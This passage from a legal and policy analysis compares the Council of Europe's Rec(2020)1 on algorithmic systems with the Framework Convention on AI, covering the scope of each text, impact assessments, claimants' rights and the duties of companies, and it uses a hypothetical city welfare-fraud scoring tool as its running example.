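The main argument for restraint is freedom of speech. Appeals to fear and hope are a normal part of politics, and a rule against exploiting cognitive biases would require officials to decide which appeals are acceptable. A government could use such a rule against its opponents. In 2019 the ministers thought that the line between persuasion and manipulation needed public debate. A treaty that set it too early could be hard to correct.

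The Council of Europe's explanatory report cites the diversity of legal systems as a reason for flexibility. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part in the negotiations, and a detailed rule on political persuasion might have put some of them off.

Existing rules on political speech mostly assume that opponents and journalists can see a message and respond to it, which is much harder when every voter receives a different one. The problem may be growing. *Generative AI, Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, predicts that disinformation will play a larger role in elections, partly because generative AI can personalise it.

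A narrow ban also seems possible without restricting ordinary persuasion. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative and exploitative techniques if they seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

The free speech argument is fairly strong against a general ban, especially one based on the declaration's three marks. It is less convincing as a reason to remove the bracketed words of December 2023. Those words would only have required measures that "seek to protect" people from undue influence or manipulation, and governments could still have chosen the measures.

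More specific rules could still come from elsewhere. A Council of Europe paper written for a group working on AI and human rights links voters' freedom to form an opinion to a level playing field between candidates. If governments read Article 5 this way, it could cover some of the declaration's concerns about fair elections.

A separate committee of experts is studying whether a legal instrument on foreign information manipulation and interference is feasible. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) welcomed this work in a draft resolution on 20 May. Such an instrument could be the kind of sectoral text CAHAI had in mind. However, it would not apply to a domestic party like the one in the example if it covers only foreign interference.

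## Which systems are covered, what must be assessed, and what companies owe

Rec(2020)1 covers more systems than the Framework Convention and sets out more specific safeguards. The treaty keeps the general approach, in which governments have risky systems assessed throughout their life and ensure that people can challenge the results. But it leaves out several of the strictest safeguards, including independent review of impact assessments and the right to a non-automated decision. It also lets each government choose how to deal with private companies.

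Suppose a city buys a tool from a vendor to flag possible welfare fraud. The vendor's staff wrote simple rules for it, such as ten points for a recent change of address and five for a late form. Caseworkers investigate everyone who scores above 20.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives little evidence that the treaty's rules for such tools come from Rec(2020)1. It cites the recommendation only in paragraph 7 and never mentions it in the commentary on individual articles. The negotiators cited other Committee of Ministers recommendations where they found them relevant, such as one from 1984 on the meaning of "public authority" and one from 2014 on whistleblowers, so the missing citations are some evidence against direct borrowing.

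### Simple rules and learning systems

Paragraph A.2 of the Council of Europe's Rec(2020)1 defines algorithmic systems as applications that perform tasks such as sorting or classifying data, recommending and making decisions. These systems "often" use mathematical optimisation but don't have to. Paragraph A.14 mentions systems "whether learning or non-learning", so the city's points score qualifies.

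The treaty negotiators began with similar language. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (July 2023) defined an AI system as "any algorithmic system or a combination of such systems" that used statistical or other mathematical methods and either generated content or assisted or replaced human decision-making. The points score would probably have met this definition.

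An asterisk marks this definition as a proposal by the CAI's chair and secretariat that the committee had not yet discussed. The chair was Thomas Schneider, who had also chaired the CDMSI meeting that approved Rec(2020)1. His involvement in both texts and their shared use of "algorithmic system" are moderate evidence that the recommendation influenced the draft, although the term was common by then.

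The CAI replaced that definition in its December 2023 draft. It used the revised definition of an AI system that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that works on economic policy, had adopted on 8 November. Article 2 of the final treaty defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

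According to paragraph 23 of the explanatory report, the negotiators made this choice mainly because they thought highly of the OECD's work and wanted countries to use the same terms so that different rules on AI would be compatible. Paragraph 24 contrasts AI systems with simpler software that follows rules defined solely by people.

The city's score is simpler software in this sense, so it most likely falls outside the treaty. If the vendor had trained a model on past fraud cases instead, the treaty would apply, even though claimants might not notice a difference. It's less clear whether the treaty would apply if the vendor used statistics once to choose the points and then left them unchanged.

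The narrower definition is practical, because a treaty covering every spreadsheet formula would have been hard to agree on. But a crude rule can also treat people unfairly, and public authorities now have a reason to describe their tools as simple. A government can choose to give wider protection under Article 22, and the European Convention on Human Rights applies to the city either way. There is little sign that Rec(2020)1 influenced the final definition, since the negotiators named the OECD as their source.

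The two texts are closer on when duties arise. Paragraph A.10 of Rec(2020)1 refers to systems with "the potential to create an adverse human rights impact", including effects on democratic processes or the rule of law. Article 3(1) of the treaty refers to activities with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". This similarity is weak evidence of influence, because promoting these three values is the Council of Europe's general mission and many of its texts mention them.

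### National security, defence and research

Rec(2020)1 contains no exclusion for national security, defence or research, whereas Article 3 of the treaty has all three.

The national security exclusion was still in dispute late in the negotiations. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), from December, lists four versions of it. Three covered only "essential" national security interests, and only if the activities complied with international law. Article 3(2) of the treaty omits the word "essential" and does not require governments to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests. It treats compliance with international law as an "understanding" rather than an explicit condition.

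Civil society groups had opposed such an outcome, calling in July 2023 for a broad definition of AI and no blanket exemptions for defence or national security, as ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reports. They did not get the definition and only partly succeeded on the exemptions. Under paragraph 32 of the explanatory report, the treaty still covers dual-use systems when they are intended for purposes other than national security. It also covers ordinary law enforcement unless national security is at stake, so the city could not avoid the treaty by presenting welfare fraud as a security matter.

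When an intelligence agency uses an AI system, its government need not apply the Framework Convention's rules on assessing risks or informing people, but the agency must still respect human rights treaties. This exemption matters because people rarely find out about secret surveillance, so they depend more on checks by others.

The defence exclusion changes less than it seems to, because the negotiators copied it from Article 1(d) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, which already keeps national defence out of the organisation's work. The Committee of Ministers adopted Rec(2020)1 under the same Statute, so the recommendation could hardly have governed military AI either.

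The treaty excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would not cover training the vendor's fraud model on invented data, but it would probably cover a trial on real claimants. Rec(2020)1 applies from the design stage. Under paragraph B.3.5, for example, states should ensure that developers stop work on a system if testing or using it shifts risks or costs onto particular groups.

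### From mandatory impact assessments to a general duty

Human rights impact assessments are the most demanding part of Rec(2020)1. Paragraph B.5.1 makes them mandatory for all systems "carrying high risks" to human rights. Under paragraph A.11, the risk can be high because a decision has serious consequences or because people have no alternative. The city's score meets both tests because claimants could lose their income and can't opt out.

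The city should therefore complete an assessment before buying the tool and repeat it during use. The vendor should not be able to block the assessment by citing trade secrets. Independent experts should review it, and the public should have access to it.

CAHAI was more selective in its final paper of December 2021. It proposed an initial review of every AI system, with a formal assessment only where there were clear and objective signs of risk. The formal assessment, called HUDERIA, would cover democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. CAHAI left the detailed method to a non-binding text. In the chapter on the public sector, it also proposed a right to human review of decisions, unless stronger legitimate reasons ruled this out.

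Stoyanova (2025) reports in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the CAI's first draft treaty, the Zero Draft of June 2022, had separate rules for systems with significant risks and systems with unacceptable risks. The negotiators removed these risk levels within months. Their reasons cannot be documented because the talks were confidential, though later changes are easier to follow.

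| Point | Rec(2020)1, section B.5 | Draft of December 2023 | Final Article 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | For all assessments of high-risk systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Publication | Assessments by or for the state should be public | Information about risk management, "where appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| People affected | Consulted, with "real decision-making power" where appropriate | Their perspective must be part of the process | Their perspective must be considered "where appropriate" |
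| Unacceptable uses | No public authority should use a system whose significant risks it cannot mitigate | Governments must set up mechanisms for a moratorium, ban or other measure | Governments must assess the need for a moratorium, ban or other measure |

The change in the last row is probably the most important. Under Article 16(4), each government decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and whether to respond with a ban or a milder measure. A government could comply by considering a ban and deciding against it. Under paragraph B.5.4 of Rec(2020)1, by contrast, the city should not use the tool if it cannot reduce the significant risks its assessment found.

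The rest of Article 16 is also flexible. Governments must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, including documentation and monitoring. But paragraph 107 of the explanatory report allows them to assess risks at different levels. For instance, a government might sort types of AI into risk categories by law and require assessments only for some of them. Even if the city had bought a trained model, it might not have to assess that particular model.

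Stoyanova argues that the treaty's lack of risk levels does not necessarily make it weaker than the EU's AI Act. The AI Act lists sensitive areas such as asylum, but a system used in one of these areas can escape the high-risk category if, for example, it only performs "a narrow procedural task". The treaty has no such exception. This is a fair criticism of the AI Act, but the lack of exceptions doesn't make up for the loss of independent review and publication.

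Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* notes that the CAI turned to developing a methodology after finishing the treaty. The CAI adopted this methodology, HUDERIA, in November 2024. It involves analysing the context and possible risks, then consulting those affected, assessing the likely impacts, and planning how to reduce them. HUDERIA restores some of the detail missing from Article 16, but it is not binding, and governments can adapt it or use something else.

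The evidence that Rec(2020)1 influenced Article 16 is weak to moderate. Both texts call for repeated assessment, documentation and attention to the people affected, and the 2023 drafts were closer to the recommendation than the final article is. But these ideas are common in AI policy, and CAHAI's work on HUDERIA is a more direct source.

### What a claimant can find out and challenge

In the rest of this example, the vendor has trained a model, so the treaty applies. A woman loses her benefits after the model flags her and a caseworker investigates.

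Under paragraph B.4.2 of Rec(2020)1, the woman should have learned at her first contact with the welfare office that an algorithm would help make the decision. The closest provision in the treaty is Article 15(2), on telling people that they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human. The explanatory report gives the example of a chatbot on a government website. The provision would not help the woman, because she never interacted with the model.

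She might learn about it through Article 14 instead. Governments must ensure that AI systems that can "significantly affect human rights" are documented, and that affected people receive relevant information "where appropriate and applicable". The information must be enough for them to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed". The city might reply that the model only prompted an investigation and that the decision was based on the caseworker's findings. Under paragraph 102 of the explanatory report, each government decides what "substantially informed" means.

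The word "significantly" sets a threshold like the general one in MSI-AUT's final draft, which the adopted Rec(2020)1 omits. A similar threshold now limits the treaty's articles on remedies and procedural safeguards, and here too each government judges whether a system meets it.

The texts also differ on what the woman can demand. Paragraph B.4.3 of Rec(2020)1 would give her a hearing, a thorough review and "the possibility to obtain a non-automated decision", and she could not waive this right. The Zero Draft also contained a right to human review, but according to Stoyanova, the July 2023 draft removed it and most of the other specific rights for people affected by AI. The final treaty requires "effective procedural guarantees" and a way to complain to the authorities. Only the commentary, in paragraph 103, gives human review as an example of such a guarantee.

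The recommendation and the treaty also differ on trade secrets. Paragraph B.4.1 of Rec(2020)1 says that trade secrets should not stand in the way of transparency. Article 8 of the treaty requires "adequate" transparency, and the explanatory report tells governments to balance it against confidentiality, including trade secrets. Under the treaty, the vendor would therefore have a better chance of keeping details of its model from the woman.

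The treaty goes further than Rec(2020)1 on AI-generated content. Article 8 specifically mentions such content, and the explanatory report suggests labelling and watermarking it, if those methods work. Rec(2020)1 has no comparable rule, probably because realistic synthetic text and images were a much smaller concern in 2020.

The Convention and Rec(2020)1 match most closely here on the idea that people may challenge a system itself as well as its decisions. Article 14(2)(b) of the Convention allows this "where relevant and appropriate", and paragraph C.4.4 of Rec(2020)1 asks companies to provide remedies for people who contest "the introduction or ongoing use of a system". This idea is less common than transparency or a right to complain, so the match is moderate evidence that the recommendation influenced the Convention. The evidence is weak for the rest of these articles because, according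 to the explanatory report, the wording on remedies is based on older human rights treaties.

### Companies and the choice in Article 3

Part C of Rec(2020)1 addresses companies directly. They "must exercise due diligence in respect of human rights", whatever their size and whether or not their government enforces anything. Under other paragraphs, they should keep human reviewers accessible, publish figures on complaints and their outcomes, submit high-risk systems to independent review, and give researchers access to data. Part C does not bind companies by itself, and it draws on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which are also non-binding.

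The treaty places duties only on governments. Under Article 3(1)(a), they must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. This includes procurement and contracting, according to paragraph 28 of the explanatory report, so a vendor's work for a city is covered.

If the vendor sells a similar model to a bank, Article 3(1)(b) applies instead. The bank's government must "address risks and impacts" from private companies, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". These can include voluntary measures, according to paragraph 29 of the explanatory report, so the bank might face nothing stricter than a code of conduct.

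The treaty's approach to private companies was a late compromise. The Zero Draft covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". By December 2023 the negotiators were considering three options, ranging from full coverage of companies to a duty to deal with their risks "progressively". The final text is closest to the middle option, which would have applied the treaty to public authorities and required "appropriate steps" regarding private entities.

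Press coverage of the final months named the United States as the main supporter of limiting the rules for companies. This can't be confirmed from the official record. When Stoyanova asked the CAI's secretariat about the preparatory documents in April 2025, it replied that states' positions were not publicly accessible.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. Critics worry that because private companies develop much of the AI that affects people, a government could sign the treaty without addressing most of the problem. Article 3(1)(b) also makes protection uneven, since the bank's customers could have quite different safeguards in two countries that have both joined the treaty.

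Defenders reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. CAHAI had already argued in its feasibility study that states would be more willing to join a framework convention, and that detailed duties might be premature or obstruct innovation. According to the explanatory report, the negotiators expect governments that don't apply the treaty's rules to companies to develop their approach over time.

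The participation argument has some support, because the United States, Canada and Japan all signed. But a signature alone does not oblige a government to regulate any company. Without the negotiating record, it's also hard to know whether these countries would have refused a stricter text.

There is little evidence that part C influenced the final treaty. The Zero Draft's equal treatment of public and private actors was closer to Rec(2020)1, but it also resembled the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which was already public.

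Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway has chosen to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, according to Stoyanova. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) shows that the European Commission's proposed decision on EU ratification also came with declarations. For companies in the EU, the declaration probably matters less than the AI Act, which regulates private providers and users of AI directly. A government can change its declaration at any time, so one that starts with voluntary measures could later apply the full rules, or the reverse.
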